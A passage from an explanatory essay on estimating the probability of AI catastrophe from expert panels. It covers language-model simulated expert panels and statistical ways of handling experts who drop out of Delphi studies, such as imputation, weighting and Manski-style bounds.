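Even a summary of someone's arguments depends on who writes it. The tournament's participants produced millions of words, which research assistants and analysts condensed into a list of the main disagreements. Karger described the result as "filtered through our understanding of what was happening". A facilitator who reconstructs a probability has to interpret further, because two people can accept the same arguments and still give very different probabilities.

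### Panels of simulated experts

Language models could provide estimates on behalf of absent experts at almost no cost. Murray and colleagues explored using them in AI risk models because few people are expert in both AI and a particular danger, such as cyberattacks. They propose first checking the language models' estimates against those of human experts.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) went further and replaced every expert in a Delphi process with a language model. The simulated experts assigned probabilities to individual claims in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Barrett and colleagues present the method as more reproducible than asking people, and potentially more transparent. Both are advantages over a colleague's recollection of a conversation, though a reproducible method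 can also repeat the same mistake every time.

In their own calculations for a small part of a safety case, each of seven components needed a probability of 99.3% for the whole to reach 95%. If the true probability of each were 98.3%, the whole would reach only about 89%. A simulated panel that overestimated each component by one percentage point could therefore make a failing argument pass.

In the most extensive test so far, *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz built panels of five simulated experts. For the cybersecurity questions, they gave the same model five job descriptions, including a malware analyst, a former intelligence officer and a compliance specialist. Each simulated expert received the evidence and wrote an estimate with reasons. Another instance of the model ran the Delphi feedback between rounds.

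Lorenz and Fritz first tested the accuracy of the estimates on questions with known answers. They took three cybersecurity tests on which various AI systems had recorded success rates, hid one result at a time, and asked a panel to estimate it from the others in a single round. They ran the panels on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since overtaken. The correlation between estimated and actual success rates was 0.91 to 0.98, and the average error was about 4.5 to 6 percentage points. Using the other systems' average success rate as the estimate gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

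The panels also used the evidence properly. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the AI systems and the tests, the correlation fell below zero on two of the three tests. But the simulated experts' plausible ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the test.

These correlations show that a simulated panel that is given similar systems' results on a test can estimate how well another AI system will do on it. They don't measure whether the panel agrees with people, so Lorenz and Fritz repeated three studies with human experts.

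| Study | Where the simulated panels agreed with the human experts | Where they differed |
|---|---|---|
| Malware workshop | GPT-5.1 was 5.0 points from Group A on average | Claude Opus 4.1 was 12.8 points from Group A |
| Ransomware study | Close to the human medians on most probabilities | Numbers of criminals and attacks |
| Ice sheets and sea level, 2019 | Wider uncertainty for later dates and greater warming | About 65 mm by 2050 under high warming, against the human experts' 120 mm |

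On the malware questions, GPT-5.1's simulated panel was 5.0 points from Group A, much closer than Group B, which was 16.6 points away. The panel must therefore have been at least 11.6 points from Group B. If all of Group B had missed the workshop, the panel would have been a poor substitute for them, however well it matched the people who came.

The human experts sometimes noticed things that the simulated ones may have missed. The workshop measured the difficulty of a security puzzle by how long people had taken to solve it. Some experts pointed out that one puzzle had taken longer than its technical difficulty warranted. On the question about that puzzle, the human groups put the chance of successful malware at 30% to 39%, and the simulated panels put it at 51% to 61%. Lorenz and Fritz suggest that the misleading solving time may explain the gap.

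According to the briefing in the ransomware study, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay an average of $550,000. The question was about the amount paid, but four of the five simulated experts on each panel started by multiplying the two figures, which gives $165,000. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. They could find and fix the problem quickly because the models had written out their reasoning, which is a strong advantage of the method. But since most of the panel misread the question in the same way, the mistake also shows that five job descriptions don't produce five independent opinions.

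### One dissenter is harder to simulate than a panel

Seven simulated experts who all said 14.5% would match the mean of the seven-expert panel, but none would resemble the person who said 60% or the one who said 0.1%. If the 60% expert were missing, the mean of the other six would be 6.9%, and adding one of these simulated experts would raise it only to 8.0%.

Actual panels of simulated experts have a milder form of this problem. On the ransomware questions, Lorenz and Fritz calculated the spread of each panel's answers before and after the experts saw each other's reasoning.

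| Panel | Spread before | Spread after |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The GPT-5.1 panel disagreed less before any discussion than the human experts did after theirs. Assigning roles made little difference. In the first round, two simulated experts with different job descriptions but the same underlying model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points, while two with the same job description but different models differed by 4.8 points. After the simulated discussion, these differences fell to 0.5 and 4.4 points. In a separate test on the malware questions, Lorenz and Fritz replaced all five specialists with five identical superforecasters, and the panel's estimates changed by only two or three points.

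If an organiser asks a language model to stand in for an absent sceptic, the estimate would therefore depend more on which model was chosen than on what the sceptic believes. Telling the model to answer as a former intelligence officer gives it a background, but people with the same background can give probabilities of AI catastrophe that differ by a factor of hundreds. The organiser could instead tell the model to be sceptical, or give it a number to defend, but then the opinion would be the organiser's and the model would only write the justification.

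Lorenz and Fritz recommend the method for estimating well-defined quantities from a package of evidence, and they don't claim to have simulated particular people. They warn that the panels' averages are more trustworthy than their spread, and note that research on simulated survey respondents has also found realistic averages but too little variation. They advise judging an estimate's uncertainty from the first-round answers and the differences between models, not from the final spread.

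They also argue that disagreement with a human panel doesn't disqualify a simulated one, since human experts can be wrong. This is a fair defence of a method for estimating risk, but not of a proxy, which should give the absent expert's answer even if that answer is mistaken. If a model's estimate is better than the one the expert would have given, the model has failed as a proxy, and the organisers should report the estimate as the model's own.

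A model might do better with more personal material, such as the expert's papers, past forecasts and written reasons. Researchers could test this on the ransomware study, because its nine experts' individual answers and reasons are available. They would hide one expert's answer, give the model that person's other answers and reasons, and ask it for the missing number. The model would pass if its guess were usually closer to the hidden answer than the average of the other eight experts' answers was. The test would be most informative for experts whose answers were furthest from that average.

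Even a good result on ransomware wouldn't show that simulated panels work for AI catastrophe. In all three comparisons, the simulated panels differed most from the human ones on questions that required extrapolating far beyond known data. Estimating the probability that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 requires the same kind of extrapolation.

### What to tell readers

Readers need the combined estimate both with and without the proxies. In the earlier example, the organisers would report a mean of 6.9% from the six experts who responded, and 11.4% when a colleague's estimate of 38% is included in place of the seventh's. They should describe the panel as six experts and one proxy, and exclude the proxy from the response rate. If the two results would lead to different decisions, the choice depends too heavily on the proxy, and the organisers should try harder to reach the expert.

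For a human proxy, the report should also state

- whether they gave their own view or the absent expert's,
- how they knew the expert's view, and how long ago they last discussed it,
- whether they also answered for themselves,
- the range they considered plausible.

A facilitator who worked from publications should list them and explain how they were converted into estimates. If a language model made the estimates, readers need its exact version, the full instructions, the evidence it received and the answers from every run. Organisers should also try at least one other model, since switching models changed the answers more than switching job descriptions did.

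The absent expert can often settle the matter with a short email. Once the organisers have a proxy estimate, they can send the expert the wording of the question and ask for a number. If the expert replies with one, it can replace the proxy estimate. The organisers should ask before they show the proxy estimate and invite a correction, because an expert who sees "38%" first may decide that it is close enough.

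## Correcting the combined estimate for missing experts

If the organisers cannot reach an absent expert, they have to work with the answers they have. Statisticians have several ways of doing this, and each relies on an assumption about what the missing expert would have said.

The seven-expert panel shows how much that assumption matters. All seven experts give a first estimate, and the mean is 14.5%. The expert who said 60% then leaves. The other six either keep their estimates or, as in the earlier examples, raise them to 1%, 1%, 3%, 8%, 15% and 30%.

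### Leaving the expert out, or keeping the old answer

Complete-case analysis uses only the experts who finished every round. For a mean, the organisers add up the finishers' last answers and divide by the number of finishers:

p = (p₁ + … + pₘ) / m

If the six remaining experts keep their estimates, this gives 6.9%. That is a fair estimate for the whole panel if those who left would have averaged the same as those who stayed. Organisers can expect this when answers are missing completely at random, but here they have good reason to doubt it, because the expert who left is on record as saying 60%.

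Complete cases are still the right data for measuring how much the people who stayed changed their minds, but their average isn't the view of everyone who started.

Carrying forward uses the absent expert's last recorded answer as the final one. If the other six don't revise their estimates, this restores the full panel's 14.5%. If they do, the result is 16.9%, a combination of six estimates made after the feedback and one made before it.

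Organisers who carry an answer forward assume that the expert would not have changed it. This assumption can be wrong because the first answer was a slip, like the 75% that one expert in the malware workshop cut to 30% after five minutes of discussion. It can also be wrong because the world has changed. Suppose all 100 members of a standing panel say 5%, and a serious AI incident then moves them all to 10%. If 40 have stopped answering and the organisers carry their old answers forward, the mean rises only to 8%. The longer a panel runs, the more its combined estimate would lag behind its members' opinions.

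### Predicting the missing answer

A natural improvement is to assume that the absent expert would have revised by as much as the others did. Percentage points are a poor unit for this, because a large enough revision could push someone above 100%, and a move from 0.1% to 1% would hardly register. Log odds avoid both problems. If L = ln[p/(1 − p)], the predicted second answer is

L₂ = L₁ + the stayers' average change in L

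On the seven-expert panel, the six revisions raise the average log odds by 0.89, which multiplies the odds by 2.44. The absent expert's 60% is odds of 1.5, so the predicted odds are 3.66, or a probability of 79%. The panel's mean is then 19.5%. (If nobody revises, the adjustment is zero and the mean is 14.5% again.)

Much of that adjustment comes from the sceptic who went from 0.1% to 1%, raising their odds tenfold. Without that revision, the average factor is 1.83 and the predicted answer is 73%.

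There is also a pattern in the revisions that a single average ignores. The sceptical experts moved a long way on the odds scale, while the one who started at 25% barely moved. An analyst could allow for this by fitting a straight line to the six pairs of answers:

second log odds = −0.28 + 0.69 × first log odds

For someone who started at 60%, the line predicts a second answer of 50%. So the same six revisions, all upwards, imply that the absent expert would have revised their estimate up to 79% or down to 50%, depending on which of two reasonable methods the analyst picks.

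Filling in a single predicted number also makes the result look more certain than it is. Multiple imputation deals with this by filling the gap many times. The analyst draws a possible second answer at random from the range that the fitted line allows, calculates the combined estimate, and repeats the process with a new draw. The final estimate is the average over all the draws. If there are K of them, its variance is

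T = W + (1 + 1/K) × B

where W is the average sampling variance within each filled-in data set and B is the variance of the estimate from one data set to the next. B measures the extra uncertainty that comes from the missing answers.

The fitted line gives a 95% range of 17% to 83% for the absent expert's answer. As that answer varies over the range, the panel's mean varies from 10.7% to 20.2%, with an average of 15.4%. The median stays at 8% because every answer in the range is above 8%.

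Multiple imputation from earlier answers works if the later answers are missing at random, meaning that people who left would have revised in the same way as people who stayed and gave the same first answer. On this panel nobody who stayed had started above 25%, so the prediction for someone at 60% is an extrapolation, and six data points can't show whether the relationship is still linear there. The method also fails for someone who leaves because their opinion changed. An expert who said 60%, then decided that the subject was overblown and left the panel, would get an imputed answer of around 50%.

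These methods should do better in a Delphi study with a few hundred experts, because for each expert who dropped out, an analyst can usually find several who finished the study and gave similar first answers.

### Weighting the experts who stayed

Instead of filling in answers, an analyst can give more weight to those who stayed but resemble the people who left. If πᵢ is the estimated chance that an expert like i would stay, then each remaining expert gets a weight of 1/πᵢ:

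p = (p₁/π₁ + … + pₘ/πₘ) / (1/π₁ + … + 1/πₘ)

Suppose ten experts in a study put the risk at 60% and the other 90 put it at 5%, so the mean is 10.5%. If five of the ten worried experts leave and everyone else stays, the unweighted mean falls to 7.9%. The organisers know from the first round that only half of the worried experts stayed, so they count each of the remaining five twice, which brings the mean back to 10.5%.

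If all ten leave, weighting can't correct the estimate. Everyone left in the data says 5%, so any weighted average of their answers is also 5%. More generally, the weights are never negative and always add up to 1, so the result must lie between the lowest and highest remaining answers. Analysts therefore have to assume that every kind of expert has some chance of staying, which they call positivity. If nobody of a certain kind has stayed, the estimated chance of staying for that kind is zero, and there is no answer to weight.

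The seven-expert panel is close to this situation. Suppose the organisers class the experts who said 25% and 60% together as worried. Only the first of them stayed, so the 25% counts twice. With no revisions, the mean rises from 6.9% to 9.5%. That recovers about a third of the loss, because the organisers have in effect replaced the missing 60% with a second 25%.

Weights can even move an estimate the wrong way. Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Censoring of Outcomes and Regressors Due to Survey Nonresponse*, used a study that set out in 1979 to follow 6,812 young Americans. By 1991, 5,556 of them reported whether they had a job, and 78.0% did. The study's published weights raise this to 79.6%, which would be correct only if 86.7% of the missing people were employed. Yet other researchers had found that people who dropped out of the study had lower employment rates beforehand than people who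 never did. (The study's designers intended the weights for a larger sample that included extra groups, although researchers often apply them to this one.)

Horowitz and Manski also explain why agreement between weighted and unweighted results doesn't show that a sample is unbiased. If the traits used for weighting are unrelated to the answers, weighting makes no difference on average, however biased the sample is. That could easily happen in an AI risk survey weighted by gender or citation count.

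So the choice of what to record matters more than the choice of formula. Thornton and Dejesus Lina (2026), in *The Politics of Survey Participation*, studied which of 22,112 people returned for a second interview in American election studies across ten presidential elections. People more interested in the campaign were more likely to return. The strength of their party loyalty and the gap between their feelings about the two parties made no clear difference, and people with extreme policy positions were slightly less likely to return.

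This evidence is about voters, not AI experts, and doesn't cover people who refused the first interview. But it suggests that an organiser should ask in the first round how interested each expert is in the subject, since a weighting model that includes only strength of opinion could leave out the main reason for staying in the study.

### Modelling why people leave

The methods so far fail when the decision to leave depends on an opinion that nobody recorded. Selection models try to cover this case by modelling the answer and the decision to respond together. In the standard version, each person has an answer Y and a willingness to respond, both of which follow bell curves, with a correlation of ρ between them. People respond if their willingness is high enough. The mean of the answers that arrive is then

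E(Y | responded) = μ + ρσλ

where μ is the mean for everyone, σ is the standard deviation of the answers, and λ depends only on the response rate. It is 1.76 if 10% respond, 1.40 if 20% respond, and zero if everyone does.

One survey with one response rate can't separate μ from ρσ. The analyst needs something that changes how many people respond without changing what they think. A randomly assigned payment would work, such as the $50 that AI Impacts offered to part of its mailing list in 2023.

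Suppose that 10% of the unpaid group answer an AI risk survey, with a mean of 18%, and 20% of the paid group answer, with a mean of 15%. That gives two equations:

18 = μ + 1.76ρσ

15 = μ + 1.40ρσ

Solving them (with λ unrounded) gives ρσ = 8.4 and μ = 3.2%. The corrected estimate is about a fifth of either of the survey's raw results, 15% and 18%.

The mean for everyone can be 3.2% only if the 80% who wouldn't answer even for money average 0.2%. That 0.2% comes from the bell curves, not from anything in the data, and bell curves are a poor description of probabilities, which can't fall below zero and which people tend to round to 1%, 5% or 10%.

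A more cautious analyst could use the same experiment differently. The payment doubled the response rate and lowered the mean by three points, so the people who answered only because of the money must have averaged 12%. If everyone who never answered resembles them, the mean for the whole mailing list is 12.6%. Both corrections lower the estimate, and the experiment would be good evidence that keen respondents were more worried. But the size of the correction depends almost entirely on what the analyst assumes about the people who never answered.

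A selection model is useless for the seven-expert panel because one departure is not enough to estimate how experts' opinions relate to whether they leave.

### Bounds that assume nothing

The economist Charles Manski has argued for decades that analysts should first work out what the data show without any assumption about the missing answers. In *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, Manski (2003) argues for what he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility, that the more an analyst assumes, the less believable the conclusion becomes.

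For a mean, the calculation is short. If a share u of the experts is missing and the rest average A, the missing experts' average has to be somewhere between 0 and 1, so

(1 − u)A ≤ mean for everyone ≤ (1 − u)A + u

When the six remaining experts on the panel keep their estimates, u is one seventh and A is 6.9%. The mean for all seven experts is then between 5.9%, if the missing expert would have said 0%, and 20.2%, if they would have said 100%. The gap between these limits always equals the share of missing experts, here 14.3 percentage points.

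The median is less sensitive to the missing answer. The six remaining answers are 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 25%. If the seventh is at or below 1%, the median is 1%, and if it is at or above 5%, the median is 5%. The median is therefore between 1% and 5% whatever the seventh answer is.

A logarithmic pool has no useful bounds if the missing answer could be anything, because a single answer of 0% or 100% sets the whole pool to that value. An organiser who wants bounds has to assume that the missing expert was not certain. If the missing answer was between 0.01% and 99%, the pool is between 1.0% and 6.7%.

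The table compares the methods for the version of the panel in which the six remaining experts raised their estimates.

| Treatment | Second answer attributed to the absent expert | Mean | Median | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete cases | None | 9.7% | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| Weighting (the next most worried expert counts twice) | 30% | 12.6% | 8% | 6.6% |
| Fitted line | 50% | 15.4% | 8% | 7.4% |
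| Carrying forward | 60% | 16.9% | 8% | 7.8% |
| Average revision | 79% | 19.5% | 8% | 8.8% |
| Worst-case bounds | 0% to 100% | 8.3–22.6% | 3–8% | 0–100% |

The mean doubles between the first row and the fifth, but the median is 8% under every treatment that fills in a plausible estimate for the missing expert.

The median loses this advantage when most of the people invited don't answer. Let u be the share who don't answer, and let F be the share of the answers received that are at or below a value t. Among everyone invited, the share at or below t is between (1 − u)F, if all the missing answers are above t, and (1 − u)F + u, if none of them are. The median is the value of t at which this share reaches one half.

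With a 15% response rate, u is 0.85. The lower limit is at most 0.15, even if every respondent gave an answer below t, and the upper limit is at least 0.85, so one half lies between them for any t. A survey in which 15% of researchers respond and all say 1% is therefore compatible with any true median from 0% to 100%. The data limit the median only when at least half of the people invited have answered.

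The bounds also depend on who is counted. In the employment study, Horowitz and Manski's bounds on the share of people with a job are 70.9% to 80.0% if they count only people who gave a first interview, and 63.6% to 82.1% if they include the 701 people who never gave one. Organisers of a Delphi study who calculate bounds only from the experts who joined similarly leave out those who never joined, who are the larger part of the problem.

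### Narrower bounds from modest assumptions

The usual objection to worst-case bounds is that they are too wide to be useful. Dominitz and Manski (2024) give an example in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*. In a national poll from the summer of 2024, pollsters tried to reach more than 113,000 voters and 1,532 responded, a response rate of 1.4%. Among those who chose one of the two main candidates, 54.4% preferred Donald Trump, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. When Dominitz and Manski assumed nothing about the people who didn't respond, their estimate was 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points.

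They then added assumptions one at a time.

| What the analyst assumes about non-respondents | Estimate for Trump | Total margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.1% | ±49.3 points |
| Between 30% and 70% of them prefer Trump | 50.1% | ±19.7 points |
| Their support for Trump is 0 to 10 points lower than respondents' | 49.5% | ±5.1 points |

Under the last assumption, Trump no longer leads, although the margin of error still includes a lead for him. Readers can decide whether they believe the assumption, which they can't easily do with a set of weights.

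Surveys on AI risk could present their results in the same way. The 2023 survey of AI researchers had a mean estimate of 16.2% and a response rate of 15%. If non-respondents' average is within 5 points of respondents', the true mean is between about 12% and 20%. If it is within 10 points, the range is about 8% to 25%. Someone who thinks the survey is badly biased then has to say how much non-respondents differ from respondents.

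Dominitz and Manski recommend reporting the midpoint of the bounds because it has the smallest possible error in the worst case, but this part of their method is less suitable here. With no assumptions, the bounds for the 2023 survey are 2.4% and 87.4%, and the midpoint is 45%. Hardly anyone would believe that figure, and it would be almost the same if every respondent had said 1%. A midpoint near 50% looks harmless for a close two-party election, but for a catastrophe that many experts consider unlikely, the range is more informative without the midpoint.

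Dominitz and Manski also call weighting and imputation useless when nothing is known about non-respondents. This is right for people who never answered, but too strict for someone who left a Delphi study after the first round, because the organisers have that person's earlier estimate.

### What economic forecasting panels have taught

Economists have dealt with changing panels for much longer than AI forecasters have. Engelberg and colleagues studied the inflation forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1992 to 2006. In that time 140 people took part, about 34 in each quarterly survey. Each forecaster assigned probabilities to ten ranges of inflation. The researchers used these to calculate each person's central forecast (their median) and a measure of their uncertainty.

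Of the 34 or so members who answered a given survey, about nine were missing from the survey a year later, and roughly ten others had replaced them. Absence was often temporary, since a member who skipped one survey had a 50% chance of answering the next.

The researchers compared two ways of measuring the change over a year. The usual method compares the median of everyone who answered the first survey with the median of everyone who answered the second, while the alternative uses only people who answered both. The two methods gave almost identical results for central forecasts of inflation, but they sometimes showed opposite changes in uncertainty. In 1998–99 and 2001–02, the usual method showed forecasters becoming less certain, while the people who answered both surveys had become more certain.

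That result is more reassuring than the researchers' warnings might suggest, at least for the headline forecast, but it may not hold for AI risk. In early 2006, when the economists disagreed unusually widely, their central forecasts of inflation ran from about 1.8% to 4.4%, so replacing a few of them could move the median only a limited amount. Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe can differ by a factor of hundreds.

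Engelberg and colleagues also calculated bounds that included people who had answered only one of the two surveys. They assumed that no unseen revision was more extreme, in either direction, than the revisions they observed. An AI risk study could use this method unchanged, since it doesn't require knowing what eventually happened. On the seven-expert panel, the smallest revision multiplied an expert's odds by 1.3 and the largest by 10. The absent expert's second answer would then be between 66% and 94%, and the panel's mean between 17.7% and 21.7%.

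Those bounds are much narrower than the worst case, but they depend on the scale used to measure revisions. In percentage points, the revisions ranged from 0.5 to 5, which gives a mean between 16.9% and 17.6%. The bounds also exclude any fall in the absent expert's estimate because none of the other six lowered theirs, but six people are a weak basis for ruling one out. The method makes more sense for a panel with dozens of observed revisions in both directions.

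The economists' data give some indication of how long an old answer stays useful. The correlation between forecasters' earlier and later central forecasts was 0.69 after one quarter, 0.48 after a year and 0.11 after four years. A forecaster's position relative to their colleagues therefore predicted their later position fairly well for a few quarters, but hardly at all after four years. If AI experts are similar, it is reasonable to carry an answer forward between the rounds of a three-month Delphi study, but a standing panel should stop doing so after about a year.

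### Combining forecasts when the forecasters keep changing

Capistrán and Timmermann (2008), in *Forecast Combination With Entry and Exit of Experts*, examined whether sophisticated weights are worth using when the panel keeps changing. They tested about a dozen ways of combining forecasts, first in simulations and then on 14 economic series from the same survey, with data going back to 1981.

Some of the methods used regression to find the weights that would have best predicted past outcomes, which requires a stretch of time in which the same people all made forecasts. In simulations where forecasters joined and left in realistic patterns, about a third of the periods had no such stretch, and the method fell back on a simple average. In the other periods, it discarded everyone whose record was too short. On the real data, the regression weights did worse than the simple average in every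 case.

Capistrán and Timmermann also tried filling the gaps left by forecasters who dropped out and later returned. They estimated each missing forecast from that person's own record, then calculated regression weights on the completed data. This method brought modest gains in most of the simulations, but it still did worse than the simple average on the real series.

The method that did best kept the simple average and corrected it afterwards. If Ȳ is the average forecast, the corrected forecast is

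α + βȲ

with α and β chosen to fit past outcomes. An average that had always been one point too high, for example, would get an α of −1 and a β of 1. When Capistrán and Timmermann applied the correction only where past data clearly supported it, it beat the simple average on close to half of the series.

They also checked whether poor forecasters were more likely to leave. Among people who had made at least ten forecasts, those who had taken part for longer were less likely to drop out, but past accuracy was barely related to dropping out.

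Only part of this applies to AI catastrophe. The most successful correction can't be used because estimating α and β requires past outcomes, and there are none. An organiser could fit them to short-range questions that have resolved, such as the 38 from the 2022 tournament, but would then have to assume that experts' errors about 2100 follow the same pattern as their errors about next year.

The case for simple averages carries over from economic forecasting to AI risk, and is probably stronger there. If elaborate weights do worse than a plain mean when economists can score every forecast, they are unlikely to do better when nobody can score any. The economic data also give little support to the idea that forecasters who leave are less accurate. This weakens the case for dropping their answers, which organisers sometimes justify by saying that those people were less serious.

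But a simple average is robust only to patchy records. It does not correct for like-minded experts leaving together. McAlinn (2020), in *Bayesian updating rules for entry and exit of forecast*, notes that almost none of the large literature on combining forecasts deals with forecasters who enter and exit, and proposes rules for these cases. McAlinn developed the rules with economic forecasts in mind, where new outcomes arrive all the time.

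### What a study should report

No statistical method can tell the organisers which assumption about the missing experts is true. They can, however, publish enough for readers to try their own. Some health researchers already plan parts of this for their Delphi studies, such as comparing people who withdrew with people who finished. A study of AI risk needs four things:

- **Numbers at every stage.** How many people the organisers invited, how many gave a first answer, and how many answered in each later round, separately for each question that leads to a headline figure.
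- **The first answers of those who left.** The whole distribution, next to that of the people who stayed, because two groups can have the same average and very different extremes.
- **The result under at least two treatments.** Complete cases and carrying forward are the easiest pair, and worst-case bounds take one more line.
- **A rule fixed in advance.** Before the first round, the organisers should write down which treatment will produce the headline figure and when they will make an exception, such as for an expert who misread the question.

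The 2025 Delphi study shows why the first and third items matter. It reports that 79% of its experts finished all three rounds, but readers can't tell whether its means include answers from those who didn't.

If a workshop is small, publishing the first answers of people who left could identify them, especially if everyone in the field knows who holds the extreme view. The organisers can ask for permission when they recruit the panel, or publish only the recalculated results.

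A full report for the seven-expert panel would take only a few lines. All seven experts gave a first estimate, but one, who had said 60%, left before giving a second. The mean second estimate is 9.7% without that expert and 16.9% with the 60% carried forward, which is the rule the organisers had chosen beforehand. Whatever the seventh expert would have said, the mean would be between 8.3% and 22.6%.
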